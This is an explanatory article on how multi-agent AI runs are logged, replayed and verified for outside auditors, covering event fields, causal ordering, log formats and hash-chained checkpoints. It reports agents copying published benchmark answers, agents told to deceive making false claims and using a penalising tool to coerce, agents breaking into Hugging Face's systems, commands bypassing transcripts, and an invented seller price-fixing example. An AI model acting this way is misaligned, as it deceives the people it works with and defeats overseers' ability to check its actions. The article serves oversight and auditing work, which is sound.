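# Recording, replaying and presenting multi-agent AI runs for outside reviewers

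## What a multi-agent run log is, and why outsiders read it

A multi-agent run log is the stored record of what a group of AI agents did while working on a shared task: what each agent read and wrote, which programs it ran, and what those programs returned. An agent here is a large language model that can use tools as well as produce text. Companies and research groups use agents together to write software, search the web and do research, and some place them in simulations, where an agent deals with the fictional customers of a fictional business. The organisation that ran the agents has both the finished product and the log. An outside reviewer, meaning anyone who examines the run without working for that organisation, usually starts with only someone's account of what happened. Reviewers read the log to check that account, and often have no other evidence to check it against.

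### The parts of a run

A run is one execution of the system, from its starting state to its end. A language model by itself only generates text. As Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, explains, a harness connects that text to the world: the software interprets the model's request, opens the file or performs the search, and returns the result to the model for its next decision. The harness also puts together everything the model receives before it answers, including instructions, earlier messages and any saved notes about the user. Two runs with the same model can therefore go quite differently if their harnesses differ. (Usage varies. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, call the prompts, tools and feedback loops around the model a "scaffold" and keep "harness" for the infrastructure that hosts and grades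 the run. The broader sense takes in both.)

When a run has several agents, the harness also has to pass messages between them. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses three existing systems that do this in different ways. In AG2, the agents hold a conversation. In CrewAI, each agent has a specialised role, and work moves through a sequence or a hierarchy. In Magentic-One, an agent called the orchestrator plans the work, delegates pieces of it to other agents, called sub-agents, and tracks progress. Whatever the design, early decisions shape later messages and actions, so one agent's mistake may first become visible in another agent's work. Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages, for example when one writes a file that another opens an hour later.

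Some runs add a simulated world. In τ-Bench Airline, a test from the company Sierra, an agent handles customer service for a fictitious airline. The agent talks to a customer played by another language model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and has to follow a policy document. The customer, database and policy are all part of the run. If the simulated customer departs from its instructions, the agent can fail without having made a mistake, and a reviewer who has the conversation but not the customer's instructions can't tell that this happened.

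### One run, many transcripts

An event is one recorded occurrence in a run: a model output, a tool call, a message or a change in the environment. The log is the full record of events across all the agents and the environment. A transcript is the part of the log that shows, in order, what one agent received, wrote and did. When an agent works alone, its transcript and the log are nearly the same, and people use the words interchangeably. Doing so causes errors when a run has many agents.

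The full log of a multi-agent run can differ greatly from the transcript of its main agent. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analysed a run for the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent built on the model Claude Opus 4.7 received a research brief and had to produce a machine-learning paper. Acting as orchestrator, the agent made about 554 tool calls and launched sub-agents 79 times, while a human operator sent 57 messages to clear practical obstacles. The run generated almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Delegated work produced 89% of them, so the orchestrator's transcript contains only about a tenth of the text. Even that transcript is not continuous, because eight times during the run the agent's input grew too long and a shorter summary replaced its earlier history, a step called context compaction.

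To find out how the agents had cooperated, Pilditch and colleagues had to join the transcripts. They wrote a program that matched each recorded opening of a shared file with earlier writes to that file by other sessions (separately logged conversations or tasks). It found 922 such accesses across 131 sessions, and 346 of them linked one sub-agent to another. The match is needed to see these exchanges because the writer's transcript records only the save and the reader's only the opening. In one case, a sub-agent had instructions to address five major and four minor findings about the paper's presentation, and then opened the third blind-review document. To tell whether the criticism had any effect, a reader needs the review, the instructions and the sub-agent's later edits. A match alone does not show that an agent used a file, since it can open the file and ignore it. The program also missed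 some exchanges that went through shell commands and direct messages.

Joining the agents' records also requires knowing the order of events. Agents work in parallel, so the entries in a file may not appear in the order the events happened. Luan and colleagues therefore store both which events depended on which and the order in which they occurred, because the same dependencies can allow several orders. No single agent's record contains all of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer responsible for keeping records coherent across agents and organisations, which seems right, as nobody else is in a position to do it.

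### What a score leaves out

Outsiders mostly learn about agents from benchmark scores, which give the share of tasks an agent passed. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gives the most thorough explanation of why scores are not enough. The researchers spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, and released all the logs, about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. They did not study teams of agents, but the problem they found with scores does not depend on the number of agents. For four of the benchmarks, they also put 2,184 transcripts through a judged scanner. A scanner is a program that goes through a log. A structural scanner extracts recorded facts, while a judged scanner has a language model label behaviour.

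AssistantBench sets agents time-consuming questions to answer on the web. In eight cases, the agent found the benchmark's answer already published, either in its dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, or in a research paper online. A copied answer earns the same mark as a researched one. Agents cheated in fewer than eight cases, because in one of the published examples the agent carried on without the answer it had found, and in another it decided against using it. The scanner may also have missed cases. Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of its flags for other behaviours by hand and found that at least 87% were correct, but they did not measure how much it missed.

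The other finding is that agents in the simulated airline completed purchases with the wrong payment card. One agent charged $2,010 to an incorrect payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. A benchmark that records only pass or fail gives such an agent the same zero as an agent that does nothing, though the difference would matter a good deal to a business choosing between them.

All of these airline cases come from one ready-made agent in the benchmark's official code, and the same reading of the logs revealed that the worked examples given to that agent included items from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues threw out its results, after spending about $1,000 on them. The wrong-card purchases are still good evidence that agents do such things and that scores don't reflect them, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. The leak is arguably the more instructive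 discovery, because it was in official code and anyone who looked only at final scores would have published inflated numbers.

Scores can be unfairly low as well. Kirgis and colleagues went back to the airline benchmark with 13 newer and older models and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. The faults included policies that contradicted the answer key and ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer. Without those tasks, the average rate at which agents solved a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that rise comes from how the tasks were selected, since the team began its search for faults with tasks that nearly every agent had failed, although it then checked each one by hand.

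Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere, where a shortcut may not be available. This is their reply to the objection that an agent which succeeds by an unforeseen route has still succeeded. The reply seems decisive for the copied answers, but it has less force where the shortcut would work just as well in real use.

Kapoor and colleagues report that they could tell from logs where an agent went wrong, but not whether it would have finished the task without that error or run into the next one. To find out, they would have had to save the state of the agent and its environment at each failure, correct the error and continue the run from there, which was beyond their budget.

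### Recording, replaying, presenting

That limit separates two jobs that people often confuse, and there is a third. Recording shows what happened, but how reliably it does so depends on the log's completeness, meaning the share of the relevant activity it contains, and its integrity, meaning that nobody has altered or removed records since the system wrote them. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), to support the claim that a system logs every external action, an auditor has to compare the log in both directions with an independent record that every relevant action must reach. Even this comparison does not prove that no action bypassed every recorded path.

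People replay a run to find out whether the same inputs lead to the same behaviour, and what would have changed if one step had been different. The word "replay" covers four activities.

- Playback shows a recorded run again without executing anything.
- Recorded-result replay executes the harness again while feeding it the stored model and tool results.
- A rerun executes the run again with live models, so that results may differ.
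- A branch follows the record up to a chosen event and continues live from there.

Confusing them leads to false conclusions. Luan and colleagues show a failed task that, when rerun repeatedly, produced different kinds of failure and sometimes no detectable failure. If a developer changes something, reruns the task and sees it succeed, the change may have fixed the fault, or the developer may just have been lucky. A branch keeps the earlier history fixed, which makes it far easier to connect the new outcome with the change. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a mixed form, in which a developer can choose any set of model calls, tool calls and routing decisions to run live, and the tool takes the rest from the record.

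Presenting a run helps a reviewer with a log of many hundreds of pages find where to look and check whether the record supports what somebody claims about it. Pilditch and colleagues put events, token use and behavioural labels on one timeline and link each label to the part of the transcript it describes. The links let a reader check a label and disagree with it, instead of having to trust the label in place of the original claim.

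### Who the outside reviewers are

The release package is the logs, settings, code and notes that the organisation gives reviewers. What it should contain depends on who is asking for it.

A scientist who wants to replicate a result has to establish that other people can reproduce it and which component produced it. Hagar ran 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from fixed search results. When a saved memory expressed a preference for a publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. He could attribute the shift to the memory because he varied only the memory and his software recorded the complete context before every model call. Someone who saw only the answers could not have ruled out the search results or the wording of a tool description as the cause.

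An appointed auditor checks whether a claim is true or a legal standard is met. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the Illinois law SB 315 requires large frontier AI developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year, and that signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must bring in independent evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want these auditors and evaluators to work inside the company with access like an employee's, including access to agent logs. Auditors are particularly concerned about selection, because the company under audit usually chooses what to hand over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes random sampling of logs as one way to find out whether a company has significant systems that its auditors never assessed.

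How much access auditors need is disputed, and companies cite trade secrets and privacy as reasons to limit it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits and found that the answer depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. More queries and computing power contributed most to estimates of how differently a model treats two groups. Access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting when a developer had passed off the response to a different input as the real one. Both experiments used small classifiers, and neither tested the value of access to logs, so the results apply to agent runs only by analogy.

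After something has gone wrong, an incident investigator needs to find out what happened, in what order, and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts that two staff members of METR, an evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to The Decoder, METR holds that a thorough investigation requires the ability to run every model involved, as well as complete transcripts or environments and interviews with staff.

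A regulator reads the log to check whether the provider has met its duties. The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, from 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. *Article 21 Cooperation with Competent Authorities*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives an authority access to those logs on a reasoned request. These rules cover a multi-agent run only if it belongs to a high-risk system.

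Journalists seldom get the log. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The story draws on reports that OpenAI and outside investigators had published the week before. A reporter working from such reports has to find out where a claim comes from and whether anyone without a stake in it has checked it. A release package that included the messages, or even a count of them by agent, would let a newsroom check the figure itself.

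## Deciding what to record

Data that a system doesn't save during a run often can't be recovered. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one AI agent could persuade, deceive or coerce another in five settings. In four of them, the software saved a token count with every conversation, so the team can report that the agents took in about 2.63 billion tokens. In the fifth, where pairs of agents did machine-learning research together, the team read the totals off a usage tracker during the experiment but didn't keep them, so the 5,787 runs it released from that setting have no token totals.

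That gap does little harm. It's much worse to lose the record of who sent a message, or of what an agent had read before it acted, because then people may no longer be able to use the run to answer the question it was meant for.

### An invented market in twelve events

Three language-model agents, sellers A and B and a buyer, trade in a simulated market for three rounds. In each round the sellers post prices, and the round ends when the buyer buys one unit. The sellers can also send each other private messages. The market is an ordinary program that holds everyone's balance and numbers the events as they reach it. Each agent runs on its own machine, and that machine's clock supplies the time. The "Prompted by" column lists the events whose content newly reached the actor before it acted.

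| Event | Time | Actor | Prompted by | Visible to | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:04 | Seller A | start | everyone | Posts 14 |
| 2 | 10:00:01 | Seller B | start | everyone | Posts 14 |
| 3 | 10:00:14 | Buyer | 1, 2 | everyone | Buys one unit from A |
| 4 | 10:01:00 | Seller B | 1, 3 | everyone | Posts 13 |
| 5 | 10:01:12 | Seller A | 2, 3, 4 | everyone | Posts 13 |
| 6 | 10:01:18 | Buyer | 4, 5 | everyone | Buys one unit from B |
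| 7 | 10:01:40 | Seller A | 6 | A and B | Sends B a message: "Neither of us earns anything at 13. Post 18 and I will match it." |
| 8 | 10:01:37 | Seller B | 5, 6, 7 | B | Reads the message |
| 9 | 10:02:00 | Seller B | 8 | everyone | Posts 18 |
| 10 | 10:02:09 | Seller A | 9 | everyone | Posts 18 |
| 11 | 10:02:15 | Buyer | 9, 10 | everyone | Buys one unit from A and reports paying 16 |
| 12 | 10:02:16 | Market | 11 | market only | Writes balances: A 32, B 13, buyer down 45 |

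Competition brings the price down from 14 to 13. Then A proposes 18 in private, B reads the proposal and posts 18, and A matches it as promised. Someone who saw only the public events would see B raise its price first and wrongly conclude that A was following B's lead.

### What each field is for

The table above leaves out some fields that would make it too wide, such as the full text each model received. A usable record has all of the following.

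| Field | What it holds | What a reader of the market log can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | One name per execution, repeated on every event | How many of a hundred repeated runs ended in a price agreement |
| Event identifier | A number that no other event in the run has | Which of the two posts of 18 a finding refers to |
| Actor | The agent, person or program that acted | Who proposed 18 |
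| Cause | The events that prompted this one | Whether A had seen B's 18 when it posted its own |
| Time | A clock reading, and whose clock it was | How long B took to act on the message |
| Visibility | Everyone who could see the event | Whether the buyer could have known about the proposal |
| Full input | Everything the model received before it answered | Whether the operator's instructions had already told A to cooperate with B |
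| Full output | The model's raw text, and the action that the harness took from it | Whether B gave the message as its reason |
| Model requested and model reported | The name the harness asked for, and the name the provider sent back | Which model agreed to the higher price |
| Settings | Sampling settings, tools, software versions, random seed | Whether a later run that ends differently is a fair comparison |
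| Outcome | The state of the environment after the action | What the buyer really paid |

The full input takes up the most space, so it is the most tempting field to shorten. TRACE, Hagar's framework for experiments on agents, records it twice, once as the context the harness assembled and once as the exact request sent to the provider. A reader can compare the two to find anything that changed in between. In his experiment on news sources, the sentence about the user came directly before the question, in a message that the user's screen would not have displayed, so a log of the visible conversation would have left it out.

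TRACE also tracks whether the software selected each memory, how it turned the memory into text, where it inserted that text, and whether anything changed the memory afterwards. Something can go wrong at each of these points. If an agent fails to use what it supposedly knows about a user, the software may never have retrieved the memory, or the model may have received it and not used it. These problems need different fixes, even though the final answer looks the same in both cases.

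An agent run can include settings that nobody chose. TRACE runs on Pi, an open-source harness that normally loads any instruction files and extensions it finds on the machine. Hagar turns this off, uses a fixed version of Pi, and still records what each session loaded. TRACE also stores changes to the files in the agent's workspace. It covers runs with one agent, so anyone adapting it to the market would have to keep such a record for each of the two sellers and the buyer, and add identifiers that link the three records.

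TRACE saves both model names because a provider can change the model behind a name. It can also run the conditions of an experiment in random order, so that a model change partway through doesn't affect only one condition. The reported name is still only the provider's claim about which model ran.

Recording who took each action requires care because the harness sometimes acts in an agent's place. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, had agents play a nine-player version of Werewolf, in which three players are secretly werewolves. During the day, the players discuss and vote on whom to expel. At night, the werewolves choose a victim, and a player called the witch may save that victim or poison someone. When the harness can't interpret a model's answer, or the answer breaks the rules, it picks a safe legal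 move so that the game can continue. It did this for 28 of 11,724 decisions in one batch of 200 games.

That is rare, but such substitutions can favour one side. If the witch's answer fails, the harness may skip her turn, while a werewolf's failed answer matters less because the other werewolves can still name a victim. If a busy server causes many failures, the werewolves might therefore win more often regardless of how anyone played. Gao and colleagues logged every substitution, retry and error, along with the number of games running at once. They then repeated one condition with 32 games in parallel instead of four, and could rule out this explanation because the logged rate of model errors was zero both times.

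### Who could see what

Gao and colleagues also have the clearest design for visibility, because hidden roles are the whole point of the game. The game engine is the only component that stores who is a werewolf. Before each decision, another component builds the input for one player, which they write as

x(i, t) = f(public history, private history of i, visible status of players, legal actions of i),

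where i is the player and t the moment of the decision. The log holds private events as well as public ones, and each private event belongs to the players entitled to it. Only the witch learns whom the werewolves attacked, for instance, and only the werewolves know their teammates. The true roles come into the analysis after the game is over.

Recording what each agent could see separately from the full record of the run lets a reviewer judge a decision by what the agent could have known at the time. A vote to expel an innocent player may have been reasonable on the public evidence, and a correct vote may have been luck. The separation also lets the reviewer check for leaks in simulations where agents are supposed to have secrets. If a buyer in a simulated market refused to pay 18 and complained about a secret agreement between the sellers, the reviewer would want to find out how it knew.

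One weakness of the record is that, according to the paper, the trace of each decision holds only a summary of the input. To confirm that no secret reached a player, an outsider has to rebuild the input from the logged events with the same version of the code, or rely on the team's own software tests, which do check for such leaks. If the trace held the full input, the outsider could read it directly.

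A message can also be visible to an agent before the agent receives it. B could have opened A's message from 10:01:40, but the message only became part of B's input at event 8. If the log didn't record the reading as an event, a reviewer would have to assume that available messages get read. Event 8 doesn't show whether the message was still in B's input at event 9, since context compaction could have removed it between the two events. The stored input for event 9 would show whether it was still there.

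### What an agent reports and what happened

At event 11 the buyer reports paying 16 for the third unit, but the market's balances imply that it paid 18. The buyer is down 45 in total, and the first two units cost 14 and 13. Anyone who took prices from the agents' messages would have underestimated the effect of the agreement.

Agents make false reports often enough to matter when deciding what to record. Smith and colleagues gave some agents a proposal that deserved rejection and told them to get a reviewer agent to approve it. Of the conversations in which agents were told to deceive, 79% contained a claim that the scenario's documents contradicted. In one, an agent built on Grok 4.20 told the reviewer that the data protection officer had completed an impact assessment, when nobody had started one. In another, the reviewer approved a proposal because a workflow was "now documented", although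 no such document existed.

After each run, the researchers asked the deceiving agent whether it had said anything it believed to be false. Overall, the agents admitted doing so in 82% of the conversations that contained a false claim. The rate was 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the Claude figure rests on fewer cases because that model usually refused to deceive. Asking the agent takes little effort and is sometimes informative, but the answer's reliability depends on the model, and a reviewer cannot know in advance how often a given model will admit to a false claim.

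An environment can also contain too little information to check agents' claims. In a code-review setting, Smith and colleagues looked at 30 approvals from conversations in which their scoring had found no false claim. In 24 of them, the reviewer had played down the fault at least partly because of an assertion that no document covered, for example that a separate job would correct the error later. Only one of the deceiving agents admitted to making its assertion up. The researchers acknowledge that their rate of false claims understates how much the agents invented, because they count a statement as false only when a document contradicts it. Operators can reduce this problem by recording more of the environment's state than the task needs.

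Agents sometimes act without mentioning it. When instructed to coerce, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made threats in fewer than 1% of conversations, but they used a tool that penalised the reviewer in 22% and 24% of them, nearly always by logging the review as blocking a software release. The messages alone would make both models look almost entirely restrained. Smith and colleagues could detect the penalties because their log records every tool call with its time, actor and full parameters.

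Even a tool's reply doesn't prove that an action took effect. An email tool may return "sent" after handing a message to a queue that later drops it. The record to trust is the recipient's mailbox, or in the market's case the ledger, because it shows whether the action took effect. Gao and colleagues took a similar approach to count how often the witch poisoned someone on her own side. They compared each poisoning in the event log with the players' true roles, rather than using what the witch had said about her target. In the 200 games where agents had no help in tracking suspects, she used poison 29 times, 22 of them on her own side. A second file, which the system had written independently, gave a matching count.

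### Which event came first

Clocks on different machines disagree. B's clock in the market run is five seconds slow, so the log puts B's reading of the message at 10:01:37, three seconds before A sent it. This error is easy to spot because B can't have read the message before A sent it. If B's clock had been five seconds fast, a log sorted by time would have put A's 18 ahead of B's, and without the "Prompted by" column nothing would have looked wrong. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct missing or faulty timestamps afterwards, but the order of events then depends on their assumptions.

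Numbering each agent's events avoids relying on clocks, but it isn't enough either, because the lists can fit together in more than one way. A's list would be "posts 14, posts 13, sends a message, posts 18", and B's would be "posts 14, posts 13, reads a message, posts 18". B may have posted 18 first, and A then kept its promise. Or A may have posted 18 first, and B ignored the message and followed a price that everyone could see. Both orders produce the same two lists, but the second is much weaker evidence of an agreement.

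The computer scientist Leslie Lamport gave the standard treatment of this problem in 1978. He defined a relation called "happened before", written a → b, which holds in three cases:

1. The same actor did both a and b, and did a first.
2. Event a is the sending of a message and event b is its receipt.
3. There is some event c such that a → c and c → b.

If neither a → b nor b → a, the two events are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other through any channel the log covers.

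Posting a price in the market works like sending a message to everyone, so events 7 → 8 → 9 → 10 form a chain from A's proposal to A's own higher price. Events 1 and 2 are concurrent. The market received A's 14 first and numbered it first, but B had not seen it when it posted its own 14, so B wasn't copying. A single running number for the whole run is therefore not enough, because it records the order in which events arrived but not what each actor had seen.

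Lamport also described a counter that is consistent with the relation and needs no shared clock. Each actor adds one to its counter before each event and attaches the result to whatever it sends. If an actor receives something with a higher number, it raises its counter to that number before adding one. In the market run, events 1 and 2 both get 1, event 3 gets 2, event 4 gets 3, and so on up to 11 for event 12. If a → b, then a always has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't prove that a → b, because concurrent events can also have different numbers. It is safer to store the links themselves, as in the "Prompted by" column. A reader can then follow them backwards from event 9 to list every earlier event that could have affected B's decision.

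The result is an upper limit on influence, since B may have read the message and ignored it. The relation covers only channels that the harness records, so the harness also has to treat a file that both sellers can edit as a channel, with each write recorded as a message sent and each later opening as a message received.

### A rule for tool calls

A tool call isn't over in an instant. The model proposes it, something allows or refuses it, and then it runs and either finishes or fails. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness with a rule for recording all of this. For every tool call that the harness executes, the log must contain a permission decision, a start and an end, in that order:

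decision ≺ start ≺ end,

where ≺ means "comes earlier in the log". The end event states whether the call completed or failed. A call that the harness refuses, or that somebody cancels, needs a decision and a final "cancelled" event, so that it can't pass for an ordinary success. The harness gives each call an identifier and puts it on every related event.

With this rule, a program can check a log for gaps without understanding what the agents were doing. A start with no end means the system crashed or a record was lost. An end with no decision means a call bypassed the permission check. The rule also keeps a record of attempts that don't succeed. If the market's operator had blocked private messages, a log of completed actions would show two well-behaved sellers, but a log that followed the rule would still contain A's attempt to propose 18.

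Jin and colleagues want a decision event for every attempted call, but the published pseudocode doesn't fully follow this rule. When a proposal is invalid, for example because the arguments are malformed, the procedure sends the model an error message and moves on without recording a decision. It also logs that a call needs a person's confirmation but doesn't log the person's answer as a separate event. Pseudocode often leaves things out, and the real software may record these events, but a reviewer would ask about them after an accident. Jin and colleagues report no measurements, so there is no evidence yet of how often the rule holds in practice or how much it slows an agent down.

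### Inspect and OpenTelemetry

Most teams start from an existing log format. Two options are the format used by Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) open-source software for evaluating models, and the generative AI conventions from OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how all kinds of software report on their operation.

Inspect comes closer to the table of fields above. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists separate event types for model calls, tool calls, approvals, commands in the sandbox (the closed-off computer where the agent works), and changes to the environment's state. A model event includes the complete list of input messages, the tools on offer, the settings, the output and the number of retries. It also shows whether the answer came from a cache rather than a new model call. An approval event fills the gap in Agentao's pseudocode by naming the approver, giving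 the decision and any explanation, and keeping the altered call if the approver changed it. Events are grouped into spans, stretches of activity with a beginning, an end and a link to a parent, so a reader can see which agent's work took place within another's.

Inspect cuts the recorded input and output of sandbox commands to 100 lines, so a long program or a large result may be incomplete in the sandbox event. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that, by default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. One setting makes it keep them all. The listed event types also have no field for who could see a message, so a developer who ran the market in Inspect would have to add that in a custom event.

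Engineers use OpenTelemetry to watch live systems, mostly to find out what is slow, what is failing and what the system costs to run. Its generative AI conventions are shared names for things such as the model, the tokens used and the agent that made a call. If every tool uses these names, a company can combine records from different suppliers' software, which Inspect isn't designed to do.

The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they were still marked as in development, with no official release. Greptime (2026), a database company, traces the changes release by release. One release dropped the practice of recording each message as a separate event, because long conversations produced so many events that people found them hard to search and connect.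 Later releases added tool definitions, details of tool calls and counts of reasoning tokens. Under the transition plan in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, programs already using version 1.36 or earlier keep using it unless someone switches them. Two agents in the same run can therefore record the same fact in different forms.

For outside review, the defaults matter more than the version numbers. According to TraeAI's tutorial page *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, recording software should leave out the text of inputs and outputs unless the operator asks for it. With that default, the market log would show that seller A called a model and then a messaging tool, how long each call took and how many tokens it used, but not the proposal or the prices. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, software is expected to record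 a conversation identifier only when it has one readily available.

Links between agents can get lost in a similar way. Developers of Drupal, a system for building websites, had recorded everything they needed to connect a user's conversation with the agents and sub-agents that served it. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* explains that this information was in a list of free-form tags, where readers could find it only if they knew which prefixes to look for. The developers added the tag for the calling agent in July 2026. An outsider who had the same records but didn't know the prefixes would have seen unconnected calls.

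Inspect's format, with full recording of model calls switched on, seems the better starting point for a run that outside reviewers will examine. OpenTelemetry suits a company that already uses it to monitor its systems, as long as the company turns on text recording and notes which version each component uses. Neither format requires visibility to be recorded, so whoever designs the run has to decide whether to record it.

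### What recording costs

If a log stores every model input in full, it grows faster than the run does, because the model keeps nothing between calls and the harness sends the whole history again each time. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the log of a 500-step run holds 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 500), or about 125 million tokens, even though the agent's history is only half a million tokens long. UK AISI changed Inspect to store each repeated message once and refer to it afterwards, and to compress the files more tightly. Logs of typical agent tests shrank to about a tenth of their size, and logs of longer runs shrink even more. Before deciding that full inputs take too much space, an operator should check whether the log is storing the same text hundreds of times.

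If something has to be left out, it should be data that anyone can recompute, not a model's inputs, which can't be regenerated from its outputs. Gao and colleagues kept an estimate of how strongly each player suspected the others. For a batch of 200 games in which the agents could see a summary of these estimates, they stored 746,703 points on the resulting curves. Fixed rules derive the estimates from the logged events, so a reader with the events and the right version of the code could regenerate them.

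Personal data is the harder problem, because full inputs contain whatever the agents worked on. For a customer-service agent, that means names, addresses and complaints. Hagar's memories included a sentence identifying the user, whom he had made up, as a Republican. The same sentence about a real person would be a record of political opinion, which EU data-protection law specially protects. Jin and colleagues tell anyone who uses their software to treat replay logs as sensitive data. TraeAI recommends keeping the text in a separate store, with only a reference to it in the event. The operator can then restrict or delete the text and keep the event, so a reviewer can still see that something was there. This works only if the operator plans it before the run, because deleting text later can conflict with whatever protects the log against tampering, such as a chain of hashes. Removing names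 and secrets for release is a separate job, which is easier when the text is already in one place.

The agents may also notice that someone is recording them. If seller A reads in a tool description that the operator reviews all private messages, it may never send the proposal, and the run would then show only how the sellers behave when they expect somebody to look. TRACE attaches its recorder to the harness so that the agent can't access it. The same software could measure how much a visible recorder changes the agents' behavior, by running one condition in which the instructions mention the log and one in which they don't. Smith and colleagues asked the agent their question about false statements after the run, when the answer could no longer affect what it did.

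Some signs of supervision are hard to avoid. For example, when Agentao refuses a tool call, it notifies the model and tells it not to try to do the same thing another way.

An agent that can run commands might also interfere with the recording, intentionally or not. The change notes for Inspect list a fix that stops agents' commands from bypassing the transcript, so before that fix some commands could be missing from it. The recorder should therefore run outside the agent's reach, and the environment should record its own events wherever possible. In the market run, the program that delivers A's message is best placed to record it, because the message can't reach B any other way.

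## Showing that a record is complete and unaltered

Even if the market program records A's message where neither seller can reach it, whoever operates the market still holds the file and could delete the entry later. An outside reviewer who receives the log has three separate questions to ask about it:

- **Accuracy:** did each entry match what happened when the system wrote it?
- **Completeness:** does the log contain every relevant event?
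- **Integrity:** has anyone changed or removed entries since?

The market log could fail on accuracy, completeness or integrity alone. If the program wrote down A's price of 18 as 17, the log would be inaccurate. If the sellers left each other notes in an unmonitored file, it would be incomplete. If the operator deleted event 7 a week later, it would lose its integrity. Cryptography provides strong evidence of integrity, which people often also take as evidence of accuracy and completeness.

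### Chaining the entries

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text, however long, into a fingerprint of 32 bytes, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i),

where e_i is the i-th event, h_i is its hash, H is the hash function and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every event up to that point. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta, who used linked hashes to put reliable dates on documents.

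Suppose the market's operator deletes event 7, in which A proposes a price of 18. The market had calculated the hash of event 8 as H(h_7, e_8). The reviewer's program now finds event 6 directly before event 8 and calculates H(h_6, e_8). This doesn't match the stored hash, so the check fails at event 8. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls, each row also has a sequence number, and the checking program reports where the first break is and whether it is a skipped number, a wrong previous hash, or a row that doesn't match its own hash. Renumbering event 8 as 7 wouldn't hide the deletion, because the hash covers the number too.

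The end of a chain has no such protection. Nothing follows event 12, so the operator can delete it and the other 11 events still form a valid chain. Event 12 holds the balances, which are the only evidence that the buyer paid 18, not the 16 it reported. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, warns that a log with its end cut off looks just like the log of a shorter run. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this by editing or deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last event.

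*aiAuthZ* calculates each row's hash from a fingerprint of the text instead of the text itself. An operator can therefore erase personal data from the text, keep the row, and add an entry about the erasure, and the chain still passes its check. Anyone could still recover a very short text by hashing "Posts 14", "Posts 15" and so on until one matched, so the system should add a random value to each text before hashing it and erase that value along with the text.

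### Lodging a checkpoint

The hash function is public, so the operator can also rebuild the chain. In the market, the operator could delete events 7 and 8, change the "Prompted by" entry for event 9 to match, renumber the remaining events and recalculate the hashes from there on. The ten remaining events would pass every check, and B would seem to have raised its price unprompted. A digital signature on each entry doesn't prevent this if the operator holds the signing key.

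The remedy is to send a checkpoint (the latest hash and the number of events) to someone the operator doesn't control. If the market had sent h_12 and the number 12 to a reviewer at 10:02:17, the reviewer could detect the rewrite, because the rewritten log ends after ten events with a different hash. A checkpoint reveals nothing about the run's content, so the operator can send one long before deciding what to release.

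A checkpoint protects only the events already in the log when the operator lodges it. An operator who waits until the end of a run to lodge one can rewrite any part of the log before then. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action where the risk is high, and one per mission in a low-risk simulation.

Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost of frequent checkpoints on a public blockchain for 100,000 events arriving at one per second. A checkpoint every 100 events leaves at most 100 seconds of history exposed and costs $6,885 in total on Ethereum, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. On the cheaper network, a checkpoint every ten events costs $22.95 in total. A checkpoint every 1,000 events costs 23 cents but leaves up to about 17 minutes exposed. They measured the computing work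 per checkpoint on a test network but assumed the prices.

A blockchain is rarely necessary, though. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves recommend one only for parties who haven't agreed in advance on a neutral third party. Otherwise a time-stamping service is enough, as is an email to the reviewer if the operator already knows who that will be. The holder must be independent of the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log run by the operator still requires trusting the operator.

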